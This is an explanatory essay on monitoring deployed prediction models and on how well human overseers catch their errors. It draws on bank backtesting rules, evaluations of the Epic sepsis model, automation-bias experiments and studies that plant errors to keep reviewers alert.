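The overall ratio is perfect, but the lender is charging its safest borrowers for only a third of their actual risk and overcharging its riskiest ones. An overlay on every score would not help.

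Analysts sometimes reduce this table to one number, the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed risk. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.05, or 5 percentage points, for Epic's revised model under the definition of sepsis used to train it. That is larger than the share of patients who had sepsis, which was 2.9%. Even a low error would not show that a model is useful, because predicting a 2.9% risk for everybody would have produced an error of zero without identifying which patients were more likely to have sepsis.

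An overseer who measures a model repeatedly needs a rule for separating decline from noise. A control chart plots each month's result with limits that a sound model's results will rarely cross. If the lender expects 40 defaults a month, the usual limits, set three standard deviations from that number, are about 21 and 59. They quickly reveal a sudden, large decline in the model's reliability but are slow to reveal a modest one. If the true average rose to 46, the monthly count would exceed the upper limit only about once every three years.

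A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is quicker because it adds up small excesses. Each month the analyst subtracts 40, plus an allowance of, say, 3, from the number of defaults and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. With an average of 46 defaults, the total grows by about 3 a month and would pass an alarm level of 25 in eight or nine months. A lower alarm level would give an earlier warning but cause more false alarms.

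Poorly chosen triggers for revalidating a model can waste a lot of time. *SMART*, a scheme for documenting clinical AI, includes an example plan with a quarterly calibration review and a new validation if the AUROC falls below 0.72 or the base rate shifts by more than 10%. If that means a relative change of 10%, a hospital with 1,000 patients a quarter and a stable base rate of 3% would have to revalidate the model about half the time because of chance variation. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the published guidance, concludes that hospitals still need more specific advice on how to monitor clinical AI.

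An overseer can also compare the model with a naive benchmark to see whether the model is worth having. For example, a shop may accept sales forecasts that are off by 12% on average without knowing that repeating last week's sales would have been off by only 9%. The benchmark also helps to explain why a model's forecasts have got worse. If the benchmark's forecasts get worse too, as they might during a strike, sales have become harder to predict. If only the model's forecasts get worse, the problem is probably in the model. An old model can also serve as the benchmark. The hospitals in the study by Wong and colleagues kept the first Epic sepsis model running silently after they switched to the second, and the second did better at every site.

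### How often does a sound model fail the test?

Bank supervisors have an unusually explicit method for checking whether a model is reliable. Each day, a bank's risk model forecasts a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, part of Bahrain's rulebook for banks, has banks count the days with larger losses, called exceptions, over the previous 250 business days. A sound model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average.

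The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose standards such rulebooks follow, divides the results into three zones in rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). A green result does not by itself suggest a problem with the model, an amber result (yellow in older versions) could indicate a problem but is not conclusive, and a red result almost certainly indicates one. The amber zone begins at the count where a sound model has at least a 95% chance of producing that count or a lower one. The red zone begins where that chance reaches 99.99%.

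If exceptions are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities of 0 to 4 exceptions add up to 89.2%. Including 5 brings the total to 95.9%, so amber starts at 5. The total first passes 99.99% at 10, where red starts. The same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.01, and 0.98 in place of 0.99, gives the results for a model whose loss limit the bank exceeds twice as often as it should.

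| Zone | Exceptions | Sound model | Model with twice as many exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% |

A sound model lands outside the green zone about one year in nine, so a bank with 20 sound and independent models should expect about two of them to do so every year. A model that is wrong by a factor of two stays in the green zone 44% of the time. No cutoff removes both errors, because 250 days contain too few exceptions to separate the two models. The amber zone exists for this reason, and in *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank (SAMA) encourages a bank in that zone to present additional information about its model before anyone takes action.

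The number of exceptions doesn't show when they happened or how large the losses were. Five exceptions scattered over a year may be bad luck, but five in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets become turbulent.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model can seem to have got worse because of how people measure it. The best-known outside evaluation of Epic's first sepsis model, from the University of Michigan in 2021, found an AUROC of 0.63, well below the company's own figures. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to what Epic had counted as a correct prediction. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at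 the time they recognised it.

The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and discarded scores that came after a clinician had already acted. Measured this way, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. Drift isn't needed to explain these results, because Epic had measured something of little use to a ward. The hospitals could have found that out before they switched the model on.

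Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adapt to their own patients. By August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, though more than 100 organisations still used the first version. An early evaluation of 35,076 emergency-department visits found an AUROC of 0.90. Wong and colleagues then followed the model in live use at four US health systems. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues also ran it silently, without local adaptation, at three hospitals near Boston (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 2026 preprint).

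| Evaluation of version 2 | What counted as one case | AUROC | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | a hospital visit | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Wong and colleagues | a score, with sepsis in the next 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3% to 5% |
| Dutta and colleagues | a hospital visit, under three definitions of sepsis | 0.85 to 0.94 | 11% at one threshold, under one definition |
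| Tuttle and colleagues | a hospital visit | 0.86 | 14.5% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | a score, with sepsis in the next 8 hours | 0.62 | 4% |

The second version is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues compared the two on the same patients at four sites, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But the figures in the table vary so much that a hospital could report the same set of predictions as excellent or mediocre.

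The definition of sepsis accounts for part of the variation. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and found between 2,366 and 5,832 cases. The mix of patients matters at least as much. About two thirds of those visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and it is fairly easy to rank them below people who are seriously ill. Under the definition used in training, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

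Whether the analysis counts visits or hours makes the largest difference. The visit-level analysis by Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore left out false alerts early in the stay of a patient who became septic days later. When the researchers judged the scores hour by hour, there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six in the visit-level analysis. They also simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after one went off, as many hospitals do to spare their staff. The AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones.

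To detect drift, an overseer should settle the definition, the patients and the unit of counting before the first measurement, then keep them fixed. Dutta and colleagues did this and calculated the AUROC weekly from mid-March to the end of August 2024. They found no drift, but less than six months is a short time to look for it.

### When the outcomes themselves mislead

Suppose a model on a ward with 1,000 patients raises alerts for 100 of them, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate if nobody acted. Another 10 patients deteriorate without an alert. If nobody acted, 40% of the alerts would be correct, and the model would catch 40 of 50 deteriorations, or 80%. Now suppose nurses and doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 40 deteriorations. The record then shows that only 10% of the alerts were correct and that the model caught 10 of 20 deteriorations, or 50%. The model appears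 less accurate because staff prevented most of the deteriorations it correctly predicted.

The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this effect in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the apparent share of correct alerts was about 65% below its true value, and the apparent share of events caught was about 40% below. The bias grew as the treatment prevented more harm. An analyst who trusted these figures might retrain or withdraw a good model. Retraining on these records would be particularly dangerous because the new model could learn that patients with alarming vital signs usually recover.

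Using a model can also make it look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient who would not otherwise have had them, the patient may count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates were in line with earlier ones. Their definition also leaves out patients whose sepsis went untreated, so an evaluation that uses it cannot count those whom both the model and the doctors missed.

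Lenders have a more severe version of this problem, because they can learn whether an applicant would repay only by making the loan. If the model wrongly rejects thousands of reliable applicants, the lender never sees them repay, and the model's record among accepted applicants can still look excellent. Overrides don't provide the missing evidence, because loan officers who approve a few applicants with bad scores choose people who seem reliable for some other reason. Low default rates among them would show that the officers choose well, not that the model overestimates the risk of everyone else it rejects.

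### Random samples and what they cost

The easiest way to find cases that a model missed is to examine a random sample of those it did not select. A hospital could have clinicians read the charts of 300 patients who had no alert. If they find no missed deterioration, the true rate among such patients is probably below 1%. At ten minutes a chart, the review takes 50 hours of skilled work, but it does not change anyone's treatment.

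A lender has to accept some risk to get the missing outcomes. Suppose it would normally reject 10,000 people a year because the model gives them a 20% risk of default, but it approves a random 2% of them. It can expect about 40 defaults among the 200 loans. At $5,000 each, they would cost $200,000, less whatever the other 160 borrowers pay in interest. The lender would learn the default rate to within about five or six percentage points, which is enough to discover that the true rate is 10%, but not to reliably tell 17% from 20%. The choice must be random, because if an officer picked the most promising 200, the lender still wouldn't know how often the rejected applicants as a whole would default.

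Randomly withholding a model's output does more harm when the output protects people. The alerts can't affect the outcomes of patients for whom they are withheld, but at a base rate of 3%, a hospital would have to withhold alerts for about 3,300 patients to observe 100 deteriorations. If the model catches half of them, as Kaiser's does, about 50 patients would go without a correct warning. Ansari and colleagues point out that the ethical objection grows once clinicians rely on the tool. Running a model silently before launch avoids this objection but can't detect drift after launch.

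Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate the prevented events instead. In the ward example, if the alerts led doctors to treat 100 more patients, and treatment lowered the risk of deterioration by 30 percentage points on average, then treatment prevented an estimated 30 deteriorations. Adding these to the 10 observed among the alerts restores the correct figure of 40 in 100 and brings the share of deteriorations caught back to 40 of 50.

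This correction worked well in simulations, where its assumptions held. In a real hospital, an overseer has to estimate the effect of treatment by comparing treated and untreated patients, and no test can prove that the comparison accounts for every relevant difference between them. The method also requires a yes-or-no outcome and a single prediction for each patient or visit, so it does not yet cover a model like Epic's, which produces a new score every 15 minutes.

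## How often do people catch wrong predictions?

Researchers can measure how often overseers catch wrong predictions only if they know which predictions were wrong. Outcomes arrive late and can be misleading, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers planted the errors. The best evidence from a real workplace comes from a software fault that gave staff wrong risk scores, which researchers could later recalculate.

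### A wrong grade beside the right answers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked each of 1,339 teachers in Greece to review one student's exercise, which already had a grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was always wrong. A list beside the exercise marked each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, so a teacher could find the fair grade by counting. About half of the teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and 5 was too harsh. The rest saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and 5 was too lenient. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the grade came from a colleague or from an AI grading system.

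The researchers measured how far the teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off in either version.

| Proposed grade | Fair grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

For harsh grades, the remaining unfairness was 22% larger under the AI label after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and counties. Without this adjustment, the difference was about 14%. For lenient grades, the label made no statistically significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 points less unfairness to 0.4 points more, which includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

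But most of the unfairness did not depend on the label. Even when the grade supposedly came from a colleague, the average distance was nearly half of the original error for harsh grades and nearly two thirds for lenient ones. Some of this may be deliberate. In survey comments, teachers wrote that a grade should allow for things like illness, learning difficulties or a student's home life. A teacher who thinks that way may be unwilling to give anyone a 2.

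The average distance also doesn't show how many teachers caught the wrong prediction. It would be 1.5 points if half of the teachers left the 5 unchanged and the other half corrected it completely, but also if every teacher corrected it halfway.

Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the list of correct and incorrect answers made the task artificially easy. Their experiment measures how willing teachers are to overrule a grade they can see is wrong. Teachers may do worse at finding mistakes in unmarked scripts, which the experiment did not test. On the other hand, no real student received these grades, and the only reward for taking part was a €0.50 donation to charity, so some participants may have taken less care than they would at work.

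### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Finding a wrong prediction takes more skill when nobody has already checked which predictions are right. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

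Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. They had more than 15 years of experience on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). There were only five people in this group, so its result for wrong suggestions is based on 60 readings.

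A radiologist who chose the wrong category despite a right suggestion must have rejected that suggestion. The inexperienced group therefore rejected about 20% of right suggestions, and they corrected about 20% of wrong ones. They probably rejected slightly more than 20% of the wrong ones, because some of them will have replaced one wrong category with another. They disagreed with the suggestions fairly often, but they were hardly better at choosing which to reject than if they had picked cases at random.

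These percentages do not predict what would happen in a clinic. The experiment used no AI, and the researchers chose to make 30% of the suggestions in the main set wrong. A real tool will have a different error rate and may go wrong mainly on images that are hard for people too. Its users also learn over months how far to trust it, whereas these radiologists had seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Sánchez's review of research on clinicians who use AI, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not as proof of an effect.

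The radiologists also never read the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes that comparison in a smaller experiment. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these falsely marked scans as unremarkable when the markings were hidden, but only 23% when they were shown. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from just 30 readings, but the fall among inexperienced readers is too large to put down to chance.

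### Errors that a person cannot see

In some experiments, participants had almost no way to recognise an error. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), people in Switzerland, most of them students, predicted how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as a favourite subject and the number of friends who were not going to college, along with a percentile recommended by either a statistical model or another person who had done the task. In one condition, 184 participants could adjust the recommendation for each of 20 students, and earned more for accurate predictions.

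Participants adjusted 63% of the recommendations. In the worst quarter, where the recommendation was at least 26 percentiles away from the student's true rank, they adjusted 60%, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. When they made an adjustment, they moved the recommendation by 9.6 percentiles on average for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones. The pattern was the same whether the recommendation came from the model or from a person. The adjusted predictions were slightly less accurate overall than recommendations that nobody could change.

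Participants' failure to single out the large errors isn't surprising. The model is badly wrong when a student does much better or worse than others with a similar profile, and nothing in the profile shows which students those are. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and received no feedback, so they could hardly have caught many of the large errors except by luck. Their slight tendency to leave those errors alone is harder to explain.

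Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, did give their participants feedback. They recruited physicians online and presented them with 60 fictitious patients, one at a time, who had an invented syndrome. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new treatment and 30 as less sensitive. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether that patient recovered. The treatment had the same effect in both groups, so the classification was worthless.

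In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the treatment, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates.

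| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Believing the classification is the more excusable of the two mistakes. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 of the "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. With groups this small, chance alone would produce a difference of at least 20 percentage points between their recovery rates about one time in six. A physician who began by trusting the AI had little reason to change their mind after one session, even with a careful tally.

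Physicians could more easily detect that the treatment was useless. A typical physician in the second experiment left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, the same proportion as among treated patients, which is enough to rule out a large effect. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Perhaps many physicians looked mainly at how treated patients did and forgot to compare them with the others. Their own choices also made the comparison harder, because a physician who treats nearly everybody in a group sees little of what happens without treatment. Similarly, a lender that rejects every applicant with a bad score doesn't see whether any of them would have repaid.

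Unlike real doctors, the participants had no patient history and only one treatment available, and the instructions did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues therefore advise caution in applying the results to clinical decisions. Still, the experiments show that a person can see the evidence against a model on the screen, case by case, and not realise that the model is unreliable, so an organisation needs somebody to count its errors.

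### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a model to help the staff of its child-welfare hotline. When somebody calls to report possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The model uses administrative records to give the case a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the software flags the case for mandatory investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

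A fault made some of the model's inputs appear as zero when the records showed other values, so some families got scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen up to the end of 2017. Most of the scores workers saw were right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to show how the workers had responded to them.

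Workers sent 66% of all flagged cases for investigation, but only 57% of the wrongly flagged ones. They set aside 43% of the wrong flags and fewer than 34% of the right ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time they set one aside.

Workers did better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results largely supported their decisions, as more than half of the families with understated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers were about equally likely to investigate cases that should have had a mandatory flag whatever score they saw, even when it understated the risk of removal from home by more than 12 points.

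A score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from the recalculated one, regardless of what later happened to the child. Even a correctly calculated score can be a poor guide to that outcome. A worker could also leave a flagged case alone without rejecting the score. The county had enough staff to investigate only about 45% of the cases in the study, and workers were expected to consider things the score did not cover, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

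The workers also probably did not know that anything was wrong with the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the software had shown them the model's inputs, which implies that they did not detect it. They seem to have judged each family for themselves, and they disagreed with the score more often when it was wrong. This protected some children but did not reveal the faulty database query. Someone who collected the disagreements and looked for a pattern might have found the fault sooner.

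### What the call workers could see

The workers heard what the caller said, which the model never used. They could also look up the family in the county's records, which were still correct because the fault affected only the copy used for the score. A worker who found several earlier reports in the file had good reason to worry about a family even if its score was low. The people predicting test ranks had no such second source, and the physicians in the invented-syndrome study had only the AI's label and the recoveries.

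But a lack of information cannot explain all the poor results in the laboratory. The radiologists had the whole mammogram in front of them, and the teachers had a list that practically gave them the answer. The call workers had other advantages, since they had learned to make these decisions before the model arrived and were deciding about real children. The study cannot separate these influences. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new workers who have never worked without the model would do as well. If not, the county's success might fade as its experienced staff leave.

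Some field evidence casts doubt on how well people catch wrong predictions. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. According to figures cited in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, staff agree with the algorithm 96.8% of the time, although its positive predictive value is only 18%, meaning that about four out of five people it predicts will reoffend do not. Staff see the system's assessment first and then press one of two buttons, to validate it or to modify it.

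These numbers limit how high the share of wrong ratings that staff catch could be, but they don't give the exact share, because the 96.8% includes all the assessments that were right. Suppose RisCanvi rates one prisoner in ten as high-risk. Wrong high-risk ratings would then make up about 8% of all assessments, and staff who change only 3.2% of assessments could correct at most two in five of them. When an event is rare, a low predictive value doesn't mean that staff should have rejected each rating, but it does make it hard to attribute such a high rate of agreement to careful checking.

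The table compares the results that allow at least a rough estimate of both rates. For the mammograms, the first column counts only the cases where the radiologist chose the right category. For the test ranks, the table compares large errors with smaller ones, because almost no recommendation was exactly right.

| Overseers | Wrong predictions changed or set aside | Right predictions changed or set aside |
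|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 20% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 25% | 19% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 46% | 18% |
| Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning (Spitzer and colleagues) | about 70% | 6% to 9% |
| People predicting test ranks (Sele and Chugunova) | 60% | 64% |
| Call workers with mandatory flags (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | 43% | under 34% |

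The people predicting test ranks had one of the highest hit rates in the table, but they were no use as a check because they changed good recommendations just as readily. Judged only on mandatory flags, the call workers look no better than the very experienced radiologists. The call workers' reputation as a success for human oversight comes mostly from how much better they did with scores that were too low. The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning had the best figures, but these are based on only four wrong diagnoses.

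### Why an average improvement says little about errors

Most research on people who work with AI measures whether they do better with it than without it, rather than how often they catch its wrong predictions. People often do better with AI on narrow visual tasks. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

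The review found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians who had access to it evidently missed much of its potential benefit.

A person can become more accurate with a model's help and still miss most of the model's errors. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and a model is right 90% of the time. If the doctor accepts 90% of the model's right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones, the two together are right 84% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3). That is 14 percentage points better than the doctor alone but 6 points worse than the model alone, and the doctor leaves seven in ten of the model's errors uncorrected.

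Trials that report only the average cannot show whether the doctor is a good check on the model. Sánchez considers the evidence of harm from wrong advice too limited to establish how large the effects are or how long they last. The review has limitations too, because a single author chose the studies and did not pool their results.

### Who catches errors, and which ones

Overseers seem to almost always need evidence from outside the model to catch its errors. The call workers had such evidence, and the people predicting test ranks did not. But this evidence isn't always enough, since the teachers' results show that overseers who have the right answer may still correct only part of the error.

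Skill at the task also helps. In both imaging experiments, the most experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions best, although even they accepted many in the mammography experiment. General education and confidence with technology are poor substitutes. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label significantly increased the unfairness of harsh grades for those under 51, those with a postgraduate degree and those who described themselves as good with technology. It had no significant effect on older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree or those less comfortable with technology. The differences between these groups are uncertain, but they don't support choosing the most technically confident member of staff as the overseer. Sánchez also mentions a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI.

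A large error is easier to catch than a small one only if the person has some way of seeing its size. A missing zero in a price is obvious to anyone who knows roughly what the thing costs, but a large error in a student's predicted rank looks just like a small one.

Whether people catch an error also depends on its direction. The call workers noticed understated risk at many levels of the score, but responded clearly to overstated risk only among the highest scores. In the mammography experiment, inexperienced radiologists were more likely than their seniors to follow a suggestion that was too high. In both settings, the errors that people failed to correct favoured the more cautious choice, either a further investigation or a more serious rating.

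People can also reject a model's prediction when it is right. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation were true. Each participant read ten accounts, each with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector rated each account on a scale from certainly a lie to certainly true, and participants answered on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for about half of the participants and 54% of the time for the others.

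With the better detector, participants moved accusations of lying an average of 17 points towards "true" on a 100-point scale, but moved verdicts of "true" only about 3 points the other way. The more confident the accusation, the further they moved it. This is partly because an extreme verdict leaves more room for disagreement, but their adjustments to verdicts of "true" did not grow in the same way. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and dislike accusing anyone of lying.

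This reluctance made participants less accurate than the better detector. The detector had an AUROC of 0.90, but participants' own answers after seeing its verdicts reached only 0.76. The poor detector scored 0.54 and participants who saw its verdicts scored 0.57, a difference that was not statistically significant. People followed the better detector more closely, so they took some account of its accuracy. But earlier research has found that people detect lies little better than chance, so they had no sound basis for choosing which verdicts to reject.

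An organisation that tests its overseers should therefore plant some predictions that are too high and some that are too low, and calculate how often staff catch each kind. A hotline that tested its staff only with scores that were too low would conclude that they catch most errors, but it would not learn how many families they investigate because a score was too high.

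## Why do competent people stop checking, and what counteracts it?

Even very experienced radiologists accepted many wrong suggestions, so skill alone does not keep people checking. People gradually stop checking because errors are rare, the model's answer appears before they have formed their own, and a proper check takes more time than most caseloads allow. Disagreeing with the model can also be riskier than agreeing, and people lose skills they no longer use. These causes of automation bias call for different countermeasures, some of which can make people reject good predictions.

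### When there is seldom anything to find

If a model is right 98 times in 100, an overseer who approves everything will nearly always be correct. Psychologists have studied this problem mainly with visual searches, such as looking for a knife in a suitcase. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people often miss targets when they are rare. When the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%, people went from missing 7% of targets to missing 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

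Competent people stop checking partly because their attention fades. The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) notes that performance on tasks that require sustained attention often declines within the first 30 minutes, and within five to ten minutes if the task is very demanding. The European Union lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

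People also want more evidence before they report a problem when problems are rare. Signal detection theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, from criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they say "yes". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but it made people much more willing to answer that nothing was there, with an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations. This is probably an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

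Suppose an employee at a lender reviews 200 predictions a day, of which 4 are wrong. If d′ is the employee's sensitivity, c is the criterion and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

hit rate = Φ(d′/2 − c) and false alarm rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c).

With a sensitivity of 2, the day would go as follows.

| Criterion | Wrong predictions caught, out of 4 | Right predictions overridden, out of 196 |
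|---|---|---|
| Neutral (c = 0) | 3.4 | 31 |
| Stricter (c = 0.5) | 2.8 | 13 |

The stricter criterion lets 0.6 more errors through each day but prevents 18 needless overrides. It is therefore a sensible adjustment unless a missed error does more than 30 times as much harm as a needless override. A missed bomb clearly does, and a missed tumour may, but many prediction errors do not.

People also tend to miss the types of error they rarely see. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency. An overseer who often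 corrects mistyped incomes may therefore overlook a type of error that occurs once a year.

### Planting errors on purpose

Airports make up for the rarity of real threats by adding fake ones. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

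There is little public evidence on how much this helps at airports, because the performance data are classified. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which airports that had adopted the system detected more threats than airports that had not, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

Their own experiments give clearer figures, though for a much simpler task. Students looked for a letter T or O among Ls and Qs, and the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 150 genuine displays. In one experiment with 81 students, detection of the genuine targets rose from 69% to 74%, and false alarms stayed below 2%.

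The benefit depended heavily on which letter the researchers planted most often. Students found 79% of the targets with that letter, compared with 71% without planting. For the other letter, the rise from 67% to 70% was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, planting did not improve detection of a letter that was never planted. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen planted most often.

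Several other remedies have done worse. Becker and colleagues list failed attempts, including making people wait before they answer, splitting the display in half, and showing people which parts they have not yet looked at. Filming people improved their detection overall, but they still missed more targets when targets were rare. Adding a second reader is expensive and has given mixed results in studies.

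Feedback can help or harm, depending on which cases it covers. Caruso and colleagues found that rarity had a larger effect when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback on planted targets leads people to expect something, and it raised accuracy further in the experiment with 81 students.

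A lender could plant errors in a queue of loan default predictions in much the same way. The software would insert an invented case whose prediction is wrong for a reason the overseer could discover, such as an income field that contradicts the attached payslip. Past loans that unexpectedly defaulted would make poor test cases, because their files may have contained no sign of trouble. If the overseer approved the planted case, the software would reveal the error at once and prevent anyone from acting on the prediction.

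Planting as many fake cases as the experiments did would be difficult in practice. Becker and colleagues planted one fake display for every three genuine ones, so a queue of 200 genuine cases would need about 67 fake ones. A lender might tolerate six, but the experiments did not test so low a rate, and six may do little to keep people alert.

Six planted errors a day are too few to estimate the overseer's hit rate usefully from one day's results, but 20 working days would provide 120. If the overseer caught 70% of those, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* likewise recommends pooling the data, and using a large library of threats that represents what screeners are supposed to find.

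Planted errors must also look real. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined images of planted threats from a large European airport. About one in six looked artificial. In some, a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe or lay at a different angle from everything around it. When 83 screeners examined 600 of the images, they found badly aligned threats more easily. The researchers estimated that without such images the airport's miss rate for planted threats would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the flaw does not ruin the measurement. It might matter more in a prediction queue, because an employee who noticed that every invented applicant had a round-number salary could score perfectly without checking anything else.

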